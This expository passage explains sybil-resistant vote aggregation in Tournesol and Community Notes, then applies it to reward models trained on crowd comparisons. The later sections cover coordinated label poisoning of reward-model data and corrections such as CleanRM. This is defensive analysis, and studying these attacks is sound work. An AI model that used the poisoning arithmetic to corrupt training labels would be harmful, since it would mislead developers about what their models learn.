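Averaging would let one voter choose the result. If nine people give a video 0 and a tenth wants the average to be 5, the tenth only has to report 50. The median resists this, but Allouah and colleagues show that a single vote can still make it jump. Suppose 100 people give a video 0 and another 100 give it 2. If ties are resolved by taking the median closest to zero, the result is 0, and one more vote for 2 moves it to 2. A single sybil can also set the median to any value on a video that no honest person has scored.

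Their remedy is the quadratically regularised median, which is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z-\theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s score. The sum on its own would give the ordinary median. The first term is a quadratic penalty with zero as the reference, and a smaller $L$ makes the penalty stronger.

The proof that each voter moves the result by at most $L$ needs only slopes. At a point $z$ that no voter has chosen, the slope of the whole expression is

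$$\frac{z}{L} + (\text{votes below } z) - (\text{votes above } z).$$

The slope rises at a rate of at least $1/L$ as $z$ increases, because the $z/L$ term rises at that rate and the vote counts can only add to it. Let $q$ be the minimum before a new voter arrives. At any point more than $L$ above $q$, the slope is greater than 1. The new voter changes it by at most 1, so it stays positive and the new minimum cannot be there. The same argument rules out points more than $L$ below $q$, so the new minimum lies within $L$ of the old one. The same reasoning in reverse shows that removing a voter also moves the minimum by at most $L$. If the voter has weight $w$ instead of 1, the limit becomes $wL$.

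The proof holds however extreme the vote is. A score of minus one million pulls the result down exactly as hard as a score slightly below the current result, so the overconfident personal scores from the previous step do no harm here. In the tied example, with $L$ = 0.1, the extra vote for 2 moves the result from 0 to 0.1.

If ten honest voters all give a video +1, again with $L$ = 0.1, the slope below 1 is $10z - 10$. This reaches zero at $z = 1$, so the result is 1.0. Adding three sybils who vote −1 changes the slope between −1 and 1 to $10z - 10 + 3$, and the result falls to 0.7. Each sybil moves the result by 0.1, the maximum under the theorem.

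When the honest voters all support +1 and the sybils all support −1, the result is the number of honest votes minus the number of sybil votes, multiplied by $L$ and clipped to ±1. With $L = 0.1$, a video scored by one honest voter and no sybils gets 0.1, and one scored by five gets 0.5. If two honest voters face three sybils, the result is −0.1, whereas the ordinary median would be −1. The pull toward zero limits the damage when sybils outnumber honest voters, but it also gives a low score to a video that only a few people sincerely admire.

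| $L$ | Ten honest voters at +1 | The same ten, plus three sybils at −1 | Three sybils at −10 and no honest voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| No anchor | 1.00 | 1.00 | −10.00 |

In the middle column, a weaker anchor does better against the sybils. The ordinary median already ignores three sybils when ten voters agree, so the anchor only adds a pull toward zero that the sybils can exploit. In this case, the pull stops affecting the score once $L$ exceeds one-seventh. On the unscored video in the last column, however, an ordinary median lets the sybils set the score. A small $L$ protects the many videos that few people have seen. One drawback is that it can help sybils pull the scores of popular videos toward zero.

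With a fixed $L$, the anchor weakens as votes accumulate, as a fixed prior does. Dividing the expression by the total voting weight $W$ gives an anchor strength λ of $1/(WL)$, which at $L$ = 0.1 is 0.77 for 13 votes and 0.01 for 1,000. The cap on untrusted weight stops an attacker from exploiting this to overwhelm the anchor with many votes.

### A limit that ignores the number of accounts

Each unit of voting weight moves the median by at most $L$, and accounts with no trust have at most $2 + 0.1T$ units between them. Together they can move a video's score by at most

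$$L\,(2 + 0.1\,T).$$

At $L$ = 0.1 and $T$ = 20 this is 0.4, and attackers can reach it. If 12 fully trusted voters choose +1 and 8 choose −1, the score is 0.4, and sybils who vote −1 can lower it to 0 but no further, however many there are. With ten fully trusted voters the cap is 3, so three thousand sybils would lower the score no further than the three who took it from 1.0 to 0.7.

The limit is measured from the score that the same honest weights would have produced alone. Sybils also dilute the weights of honest newcomers, which can double the shift. Suppose 20 trusted voters split evenly between +1 and −1, and four honest newcomers vote +1. The newcomers each get a full vote, which uses the whole cap, and the score is 0.4. If several thousand sybils then vote −1, they take nearly all of that weight, and the score drops to about −0.4. The limit at $T$ = 20 is therefore 0.8 when measured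 from the score without sybils.

Because the cap grows with $T$, the formula's bound is too loose to be useful on popular videos. At $T$ = 1,000 it permits a shift of 10, on a scale where most scores have a size of about 1. By then, the median's ordinary robustness is what limits the sybils' influence. When honest voters have a total weight of 100, all of it trusted, the sybils have a weight of 12, and the plain median must stay between the 44th and 56th percentiles of honest opinion. That range is narrow if most honest voters roughly agree, but if they split into two distant camps of similar size, even a small shift in percentile can move the result from one camp to the other.

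Trusted addresses remain the weak point. One address can support up to 4 units of trust through vouching, and those 4 units raise the cap by another 0.4. An attacker who obtains $k$ addresses therefore adds up to $4.4k$ units of weight and can move a score by a further $0.44k$. At $T$ = 20, a single bought or stolen address gives an attacker slightly more influence than any number of anonymous accounts. Tournesol's defence depends on how well its domain list limits the number of trusted addresses an attacker can get, rather than on how many accounts exist.

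The pipeline has something like the safety and liveness of the voting rules, but each is a matter of degree. Sybils can always move a score a little, and the trusted majority on a well-watched video can always move its score away from the reference.

### A low quantile and a low zero

Tournesol sets $L$ at 0.1 by default, as in the examples, but replaces the median with the 20% quantile, the level with four-fifths of the voting weight above it. It keeps the quadratic pull toward zero. A vote below the current score pulls the score down four times as hard as a vote above pulls it up, so a high score requires broad approval.

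This makes promotion harder and demotion easier. Return to the ten honest voters at +1 and the three sybils at −1. The downward pull is now 3 × 4 = 12 against an upward pull of 10, so the final score is negative, where the median gave 0.7. More generally, suppose every trusted voter likes a video and the sybils use the whole cap to oppose it. The sybils can push the score below zero when

$$4\,(2+0.1\,T) > T,$$

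which holds for any trusted weight below 13.3. With a median the same attack works only below 2.2. In the other direction, sybils can lift a video that every trusted voter dislikes above zero only if the trusted weight is below 0.51, so a single fully trusted critic is enough to prevent it.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm. A platform that recommends videos to strangers may prefer leaving a good video unseen to promoting a bad one. Allouah and colleagues point out that low scores can amount to censorship and high scores to celebration. The 20% quantile guards mainly against undeserved celebration, and it also gives any sincere group with a fifth of the voting weight something close to a veto.

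The position of zero matters for the same reason. Before aggregation, the default pipeline shifts the scale so that about 15% of scores fall below zero. An unknown video therefore starts near the bottom of what contributors have rated and needs support to rise. The developers thus chose a pessimistic reference rather than a neutral one. Allouah and colleagues contrast their method with the work of Meir and colleagues, which depends on a special option called Reality as its anchor. Allouah and colleagues use the number zero as the anchor instead of a special option among the videos.

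### Putting contributors on one scale

A median of people's scores makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for everyone. Some people use the whole scale, while others stay near the middle. Some watch only good videos, so they give their lowest score to a video most viewers would enjoy.

In an example from *Robust Sparse Voting*, four options have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score only the first three and give them −3, −2 and 0. The other half score only the last three and give them 0, 4 and 6. All the voters agree about the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps. One way to put their scores on a common scale is to stretch each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, then average them. This gives the four options 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, but the true scores on that scale are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The distortion persists however many people vote, because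 the two halves scored different sets of options. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method that normalises each voter separately can avoid this kind of failure.

Their algorithm, Mehestan, therefore normalises voters against one another. After stretching each voter's scores, it compares how far apart two voters place options they have both scored. In the example, both groups put a gap of 2/3 between the second and third options, so neither group's scale needs to change. Mehestan then compares the levels of the scores. The first group's scores for those two options are higher by 1/3, so it shifts that group's scores down by 1/6 and the other group's up by 1/6. The four options end up at −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, with gaps in the correct ratio of 1 to 2 to 1. The regularised median then combines the adjusted scores.

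This step opens a new line of attack. Voters now influence how the algorithm rescales one another's scores, so a sybil could submit absurd gaps to stretch or shrink an honest person's scale. Mehestan guards against this with a clipped average. It computes the regularised median of the suggested adjustments, moves any suggestion beyond a maximum distance from the median back to that distance, and averages the results. The maximum distance grows with the number of voters. If all suggestions lie within Δ of zero, the procedure returns their exact average once at least $8\Delta/L$ people have contributed, which is 80 people for Δ = 1 and $L$ = 0.1. With fewer people, it may alter honest suggestions too.

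Mehestan recovers preferences that everyone shares under the following conditions. All voters must agree once differences of scale are set aside. Any two voters must have at least two options in common to which each gave different scores. And the number of people who score each option must exceed

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2.$$

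For the four options above, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so $N_0$ is $128/L$. At $L$ = 0.1, the theorem's guarantee requires more than 1,280 people to score every option, even though they all agree and none of them is fake. With 100 evenly spaced options, it requires more than 784,000. Halving each voter's influence doubles the required participation. These numbers are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could lower them.

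Mehestan as a whole is $L$-Lipschitz resilient because its internal steps each use $L/7$, which leaves room for their effects to compound. Tournesol's default pipeline sets a separate limit of 0.1 for each of four steps: the common scale, the zero point, the final rescaling and the aggregation. A fake account might act through all four. The limit of 0.4 at $T$ = 20 covers only the final aggregation. If the same cap on weight applied to every step and the effects simply added up, the limit would become 1.6. A distortion in one step could also enlarge the effect of the next.

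Tournesol also lets at most 100 users set the common scale. This saves a lot of computation, because in the worst case Mehestan compares every pair of options for every pair of voters. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods built on a chosen group of reference users usually lose Lipschitz resilience, because the result can jump when the group's membership changes. An attacker might cause such a jump by getting an account into the group or pushing someone else out. The theorem for Mehestan therefore doesn't automatically cover the deployed version.

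### Tests with simulated voters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 options. They drew the true scores from a Gaussian distribution and gave each honest voter a random scale and starting point. Each voter scored only a small random subset of the options. The simulation then removed scores for the best fifth of the options from half the voters, and scores for the worst fifth from the other half. They measured success by the correlation between the final scores and the true ones, averaged over 20 runs.

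Without attackers, setting $L$ to 0.1 reduced the correlation only slightly compared with no limit. The plain median failed to recover the true scores because it did not correct for differences of scale. Stretching each voter's scores before taking the median worked better than Mehestan when data were scarcest, probably because too few voters had scored the same options. Mehestan did better once voters scored more options.

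In the runs with attackers, the malicious voters all submitted an identical set of random scores covering every option, while each honest voter scored about 8% of the options. At that rate, the attackers supply half of all scores once they make up 7.4% of the voters. Mehestan was much more resilient to them with $L$ = 0.1 than with no limit, where they could corrupt the common scale.

This is good evidence that the limit helps when there are few honest votes, but the test is easier than a real attack in two ways. The attackers voted at random, whereas a real attacker would pick a target. The honest voters all had the same underlying preferences, so the small loss of accuracy at $L$ = 0.1 does not show how the method treats an honest minority. The experiment also gave every account an equal vote, so it did not test the cap on untrusted weight.

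Tournesol distributes Solidago as an open-source package with scripts for two further experiments on synthetic data, one on resilience and one on bias from uneven engagement. The platform runs the pipeline on real contributors' comparisons, but measuring its resistance to sybils on live data requires knowing which accounts are fake and what the scores would have been without them. Adding known fake accounts to a copy of the real data would give a better estimate.

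Solidago leaves open how to handle direct ratings, in which a contributor scores a single video without comparing it to another. SCoRa, a model from Fageot and colleagues that accepts both ratings and comparisons, could replace the step that fits each contributor's scores. The cap and the regularised median would work as before, since they take only the finished scores as input. The documented default still uses only comparisons.

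### Borrowing the method for a reward model

Two parts of the design could carry over to reward models, though the following results come from the earlier proofs, not from experiments.

A developer can weight each annotator's comparisons in the loss according to a capped voting right. The untrusted share of the total weight is then at most

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2+0.1\,T}{2+1.1\,T},$$

which can go straight into the limit of $2\varepsilon G/\lambda$ for a table of scores. With $T$ = 20 the share is at most one-sixth, and at λ = 1.41 the scores move by at most 0.33, however many accounts the attacker opens. The developer must cap each account's total weight and divide it among that account's comparisons, or busy accounts will regain the advantage. What doesn't carry over is the separate cap for each video. Preference datasets often have only one or two votes on each pair of answers, and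 a cap that always allows 2 votes would never bind. The developer would have to apply it to groups of similar comparisons, and an attacker would look for gaps between the groups.

The proof for the regularised median holds however each voter's score was computed, so the scores could come from neural networks, and it doesn't need the convexity that deep networks lack. A developer could train a separate reward model for each annotator, using only that person's comparisons, and score each new answer by the regularised median of all the models' outputs. Each unit of voting weight would then move the score of any answer by at most $L$, including answers no rater had seen. At $L$ = 0.1 and $T$ = 20, sybils without trusted addresses could shift any reward by at most 0.4.

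This guarantee is real but modest. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a shift of 0.4 in the rewards can still change an answer's probability by a factor of $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, and β must rise to 1 to bring the factor down to 2.2. The method also disadvantages honest annotators, because few of them label enough comparisons to train a useful model of their own. A model trained on fifty comparisons will be inaccurate on most answers. Training one model per group of annotators would provide more data for each model, but an attacker with one account in every group could then influence all of them.

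## Community Notes and its pull toward neutral ratings

Tournesol limits the weight of untrusted accounts before it counts their votes. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), instead uses rating histories and gives a note the most credit when people who usually disagree with each other support it. Its users rate single notes instead of comparing answers, and its scores determine what people see, not how a language model behaves. It is still relevant to reward models because it pulls scores toward a fixed reference, runs on more than a hundred million ratings, and attracts groups that try to manipulate it.

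### How X decides which notes to show

Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. The service began in 2021 as Birdwatch and at first used a simple majority. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X replaced majority rule on 28 February 2022 with the current method, called bridging. A note needs at least five ratings before it can receive a label.

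The method counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint $f_u$ by the note's viewpoint $f_n$, so it raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign. The software finds the single axis that best explains who disagrees with whom. No one defines this axis in advance, but it usually turns out to be political. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one axis to avoid overfitting and that X expects to add more as the data grow.

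Write $e_{un}$ for the prediction error, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. The software fits all these numbers together by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{ratings}} \Bigl[e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2+f_u^2)\Bigr].$$

This is a quadratic penalty with zero as the reference for every parameter. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X shows a note when $i_n$ exceeds 0.40 and $f_n$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In January 2025, only 7.9% of about 1.85 million notes had qualified as "helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

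Zero is a low score for a note, although it is neutral on the viewpoint scale. Among the notes that *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examined, the median score was 0.24 and only a quarter scored below 0.13. Pulling a note's score toward zero therefore treats the note as worse than most, much as Tournesol starts an unknown video near the bottom of its scale.

### Why support from one side falls short

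Once the raters' numbers are fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line that relates each rating, minus μ and the rater's generosity, to the rater's viewpoint. The line's slope is $f_n$, and its height at viewpoint zero is $i_n$. For a typical rater, μ and generosity are each about 0.17, so "helpful" becomes 0.66 and "not helpful" becomes −0.34.

Suppose everyone who rates a note has the same viewpoint $f$ and calls it helpful. A flat line at 0.66 fits these ratings perfectly, but so does a sloping line that passes through 0.66 at $f$ and is much lower at zero. The penalty settles the choice, and it charges five times as much for height as for slope. The cheapest line that fits has

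$$i_n = \frac{0.66}{1+5f^2}.$$

At $f$ = 0.5 this is 0.29, however many people rate the note. A group whose members are all further than about 0.36 from zero cannot raise a note above 0.40 by itself. If half the supporters are at +0.5 and half at −0.5, no slope fits both halves, so the model has to account for their agreement through $i_n$.

### Why a thinly rated note stays hidden

How the penalty treats notes with few ratings depends on a detail that the formula above gets wrong. As written, it adds the penalty once per rating, so a note with five ratings would shrink no more than a note with five thousand. Selvam and colleagues explain that X's production code instead multiplies every note's penalty by the average number of ratings per note. The January 2025 totals put that average at about 69. The pull on a note's score is then as strong as 0.15 × 69, or about ten, extra ratings at zero,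 which makes it a close relative of the virtual votes for the status quo. With $n$ unanimous "helpful" ratings from a balanced group, the score is

$$i_n = \frac{0.66\,n}{n+10.3}.$$

The table applies the production penalty to notes that every rater calls helpful. These are worked examples with the raters' numbers held fixed, and X's filters would change the average of 69 somewhat.

| "Helpful" ratings | Half from +0.5, half from −0.5 | All from +0.5 |
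|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The balanced note passes 0.40 at its sixteenth rating. Like the effect of any fixed prior, the pull toward neutral weakens as ratings accumulate, so it protects new notes far more than established ones.

The penalty delays honest contributors' notes, because a good note stays hidden until enough people have rated it. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for the notes that do appear, by which time most posts have passed their peak. The penalty also makes notes easier to suppress. In one example, a note has 50 ratings from a balanced group, in which hostile raters from both sides vote "not helpful" and everyone else votes "helpful". Nine hostile ratings are enough to keep the note hidden, compared with 13 without the penalty.

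The bound for Bradley–Terry scores doesn't apply to Community Notes, because it requires a convex loss and multiplying two unknown viewpoints makes the Community Notes loss non-convex. The evidence about hostile groups therefore comes from experiments, which don't guarantee protection.

### Simulated raters, biased and hostile

Nobody knows how helpful a real note is, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters whose true helpfulness, generosity and viewpoints they could choose. They generated about 1.84 million ratings by 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes, matched the spread of ratings to real data, and ran X's open-source code on the result. They then counted how many helpful notes stayed hidden and how many unhelpful notes were published.

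When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the code hid 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With realistically sparse ratings it did much worse, even though every rater was honest. It hid 30–40% of helpful notes in the mildest condition and more than 80% when raters varied widely in generosity. When notes were strongly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. Other settings also differed between the full and sparse simulations, so missing ratings may not explain the whole gap.

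Truong and colleagues then added raters who vote against notes they consider good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently and without coordinating, the code published no helpful notes. Raters who attacked only notes with one viewpoint had to make up about 20% of the total to suppress every helpful note on that side, and they left the other side almost untouched. If honest raters were polarised or preferred notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

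X's code includes a filter meant to catch hostile raters by dropping anyone whose ratings match the eventual verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. The filter removed most hostile raters while they were rare, but once they reached about 12%, they had shifted the verdicts enough to look accurate. Against coordinated attackers, most of the raters it removed were honest, and switching it off made little difference to the results.

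Five per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data is about 58,000 accounts, so attacking the whole system would be difficult. But the simulations assigned raters to notes at random, which kept the share of hostile raters about the same on every note. On X, contributors choose what to rate, so a much smaller group can make up a fifth of the ratings on one note.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an attempt of this kind, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful after it had gained "helpful" status. The note lost that status after about a day. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, and they may all have been real people with one account each.

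### Accounts that appear to disagree

Hostile raters can also try to get a bad note published. Bridging makes this harder than it would be under a simple vote count, because the note's supporters must appear to hold different viewpoints. But the system infers those viewpoints only from past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories and then have them all rate the same note helpful.

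Selvam and colleagues studied this attack on a copy of X's public data from January 2025. Four of the paper's seven authors disclose that they work on Community Notes at xAI. In their simulation, 100 hostile accounts with 100 ratings each ended up with viewpoints spread from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would lift each note less than two weeks old above 0.40. The two right-hand columns assume different limits on the viewpoints an attacker's accounts can reach.

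| Notes with a starting score below | Movable with under 10 ratings, viewpoints within ±0.4 | Same, viewpoints within ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, so most of the movable notes lie between the median and the threshold, where honest raters already half approve. The attack can't rescue a note that raters across the spectrum dislike, at least not with fewer than ten ratings. These counts are probably somewhat too high in one respect, because the calculation assumes that nobody else responds to the note, and too low in another, because the method for choosing ratings isn't guaranteed to find the attack that needs the fewest ratings.

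The paper estimates that attacking one note would cost $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each. Accounts must be six months old before they can rate notes, and the estimate doesn't include the cost of that wait. An attacker could reuse the accounts on many notes, but this would make them easier to detect.

The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score in the core model. In the table of unanimous ratings, the note with 100 supporters at +0.5 scores 0.28. If one more person, at +1, rates it unhelpful, the best-fitting line becomes less steep and its height at zero, which is the note's score, rises to 0.34. The generalised Bradley–Terry models behind Tournesol rule out this kind of reversal for comparisons.

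### New accounts look neutral

An attacker may not need to build a convincing rating history. The penalty pulls each rater's viewpoint toward zero, so a new account with few ratings looks like a moderate, the sort of rater whose approval matters most. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, call this prior "both a strength and a vulnerability". Without it, the viewpoints of people who rarely vote would be mostly noise, and note scores would be unstable.

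This happens because the model subtracts the part of a rater's approval that it attributes to shared viewpoint. Suppose a note has a viewpoint of 0.6 and a rater known to sit at 0.5 calls it helpful. The model attributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of that approval to viewpoint, so only 0.36 of the adjusted 0.66 counts toward the note's helpfulness. If a new account with the same politics casts the same vote, the model places it at zero and subtracts nothing, so all 0.66 counts. In the table of unanimous ratings, a group of raters at zero would produce the same scores as the balanced group, although they might all be partisans of one side with short histories.

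New raters lose this advantage slowly. X's data held about 115 ratings per rater in June 2025. If the penalty on raters scales with that average, as the penalty on notes scales with the average number of ratings per note, a partisan who rates strongly slanted notes appears to hold a viewpoint about 42% as strong as their real one after ten ratings and 78% as strong after fifty. Sincere newcomers get the same extra influence, but the harm comes from someone who can keep opening new accounts.

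Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater a further number, ρ, that measures how closely their ratings track quality once viewpoint is taken out. The model becomes

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u f_n,$$

and each rater's influence on a note's score is proportional to ρ. The penalty pulls ρ toward 1, which reproduces the existing method. For a rater whose ratings have nothing to do with quality, the fitted value is

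$$\rho_u \approx \frac{\lambda}{B_u+\lambda},$$

where $B_u$ is the sum of the squared scores of all the notes they have rated. Each further uninformative rating adds to $B_u$ and reduces the rater's weight. With the strength used in the experiments, λ is about 2.2, so 35 such ratings on notes with scores of ±0.25 would halve it.

Goyal and colleagues show that the simpler approach of trusting raters whose behaviour the model predicts well rewards the wrong people, because committed partisans and those who always click "helpful" are the most predictable. Their ρ is almost unrelated to how extreme a rater's viewpoint is.

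The researchers tested the method on about 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing method to reach the same accuracy, measured as agreement with each method's own later scores. That would let honest raters get a good note published sooner. The researchers also replaced the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters with ones that were partisan, random or always "helpful". The corrupted raters' average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters' average weight stayed at 1 or slightly above.

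Coordinated attacks were harder to resist. The researchers formed 100 groups of raters from one side and had each group vote down well-regarded notes from the other side. The new method reduced the average squared movement of the targeted scores by 8% for groups of ten, 39% for groups of forty and 31% for groups of eighty. The square root of that average, a more intuitive measure of distance, fell by only 4%, 22% and 17%.

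These tests don't cover the weakness the paper describes in new accounts. Every attacker had at least 50 earlier ratings, whereas a rater with no history starts at ρ = 1, with full weight and an apparently neutral viewpoint. The method lowers the weight of accounts that rate badly for a long time, but an attacker can discard those accounts. Goyal and colleagues suggest pulling ρ toward 0 instead, so that new raters would have to earn their influence. They expect this to resist manipulation better but to slow the scoring of new notes, and they didn't test it. They acknowledge that an attacker could still rate honestly to build up weight and then use it against a few targets.

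Sincere raters who disagree with the crowd for reasons other than politics also lose weight. The lowest tenth of raters fell to 0.79 of their normal weight or less, and the lowest hundredth to 0.48 or less. Goyal and colleagues reply that an expert who spots a flaw others missed will regain weight once later ratings agree, but this doesn't help if the crowd never comes to agree with the expert.

### Protections outside the core model

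X doesn't rely on the fitted scores alone. Raters must verify a phone number with a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues also list several checks that run on top of the core model:

- X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can drop their ratings or recompute the scores without them.
- It recomputes scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and asks for more ratings if a note then does badly.
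- A published note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero.
- If many raters attach critical tags, such as one for unreliable sources, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

*Gaming Consensus* predicts that the check for similar accounts is best suited to stopping its attack, especially if someone reuses accounts. It also predicts that the minimum from each side adds little, because the attack already supplies accounts on both. However, its experiments covered only the core model. Truong and colleagues describe just one safeguard, the filter for inaccurate raters, and Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of the core model. The three studies therefore show how the scoring formula responds to hostile raters, but not how often an attack would get past the full system.

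X added another protection because of work by Selvam and colleagues. X now asks a sample of contributors to rate a note and computes a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note can't become "helpful". When X samples 1% of contributors, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, which would raise the estimated price of an attack from $30 to about $3,000. The $3,000 estimate comes from the cost formula, and the paper reports no simulated attack against the new check.

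Sampling works because it stops an attacker from concentrating accounts on one target, so the hostile share of the sample stays close to the hostile share of all contributors. As described, though, the check can only withhold "helpful" status, so it doesn't help a good note that a hostile group has voted down.

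## Reward models anchored to a small set of trusted comparisons

The sampling check on Community Notes works because X decides who rates. A developer training a reward model can get the same advantage by paying a few known people to label a small set of comparisons carefully. These comparisons serve as the reference for a much larger set collected from strangers. Several recent papers test versions of this idea on neural reward models, though most simulate careless raters rather than sybils.

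### From vetted comparisons to a reference

In the simplest version, the developer trains a reward model on the vetted comparisons alone and uses its scores as θ0 when training on the large set. But a small vetted set gives an imprecise reference. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. Fifty vetted comparisons of A and B estimate that gap with a standard error of about 0.31, so the reference could be 0.3 or 1.4. Most pairs in a large dataset will have no vetted comparisons, so the accuracy of their reference scores depends on how well the first reward model generalises from other pairs.

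Errors in the reference carry over into the final scores. In the one-pair equation for the quadratic penalty, a small change in the reference gap moves the fitted gap by a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + s}$$

of that change, where $s$ is the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 at a gap of zero. The fraction is 29% at λ = 0.1 and 80% at λ = 1. A strong anchor therefore makes the vetted raters a better target for bribery.

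A developer can also use the vetted set to estimate properties of the untrusted labels, such as how often they are wrong, and correct for them.

### CleanRM

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, take this second approach. Their method uses labels on single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than comparisons, and they leave the extension to comparisons for future work. They assume that every answer is truly good or bad and that the recorded label is sometimes wrong. Write μ for the chance that a good answer gets a "bad" label, and ν for the chance that a bad answer gets a "good" one. Then

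$$P(\text{labelled good}) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,P(\text{truly good}) + \nu.$$

Both rates can vary between answers. Annotators will agree about a reply that ignores a clear instruction but disagree about one that offers sympathy instead of practical help.

Training starts with a small network that takes the language model's internal representation of an answer as input and predicts μ and ν. The software uses these predictions to invert the equation, converting each recorded label into an estimate of the true one. With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a "good" label becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a "bad" label becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Neither number is a valid probability, but their average over many labels is correct.

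The software then uses optimal transport to compare the corrected labels with the vetted ones. It finds the way of matching the two collections that gives the smallest total mismatch, where a pair's mismatch is larger if the labels differ or the answers are dissimilar. Training adjusts the estimates of μ and ν to reduce this total, so that similar answers end up with similar labels in both sets.

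Finally, the reward model trains on the large set with a corrected loss. When the recorded label is "good", the loss is

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

where $\ell_{\text{good}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ are the ordinary losses for the two labels. The formula for a "bad" label swaps the roles. If μ and ν are right, the errors cancel on average and the expected loss equals the loss on perfectly clean labels.

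The proof requires the rates μ and ν to sum to less than 1 for every answer, since otherwise the labels are uninformative or misleading. Learning these rates also requires vetted examples of both good and bad answers close to each answer in the large set.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They set aside 5% of the training labels as the vetted set and flipped some of the rest, with probabilities that varied by answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always guessing the average.

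| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 20 rival methods | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, although other methods had lower absolute errors. Letting the rates vary by answer mattered a great deal, because R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.100 with a single rate for the whole dataset. Even with only a fifth of the vetted set (about 1% of the training labels) and a flip rate of 20%, R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

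The gains carried over to language models trained with these rewards. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, an automated judge rated 79% of Qwen3-8B's answers safe after training with CleanRM, compared with 67% after ordinary training.

### Coordinated labels

None of these experiments included an attacker, but the equations can be applied to one. Suppose honest raters call an answer good 70% of the time, and sybils supply 40% of its labels and always call it bad. The recorded share of "good" labels is then 42%. With the correct rates, μ = 0.4 and ν = 0, the formula recovers 0.42/0.6 = 70%. So CleanRM could in principle undo a coordinated attack that supplies more than a third of the labels, which no voting rule based only on the ballots can guarantee.

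The right rates are hard to find. If the network sets both at 0.2, the corrected share is (0.42 − 0.2)/0.6 = 37%, which is further from the truth than the raw labels were. The correction divides by 1 − μ − ν, so it magnifies any error in the labels that the rates don't account for. At μ = ν = 0.4, each label has five times its ordinary effect.

CleanRM needs vetted examples from a targeted group of answers to estimate the rates on that group. Wu and colleagues needed to reverse only about 90 labels in a dataset of 30,000. If a random 5% of labels are vetted, a group of 90 similar answers will contain four or five vetted ones on average, and a group of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. Even a group with several vetted answers may not include both harmful and harmless ones, because near-copies of a harmful answer are all harmful.

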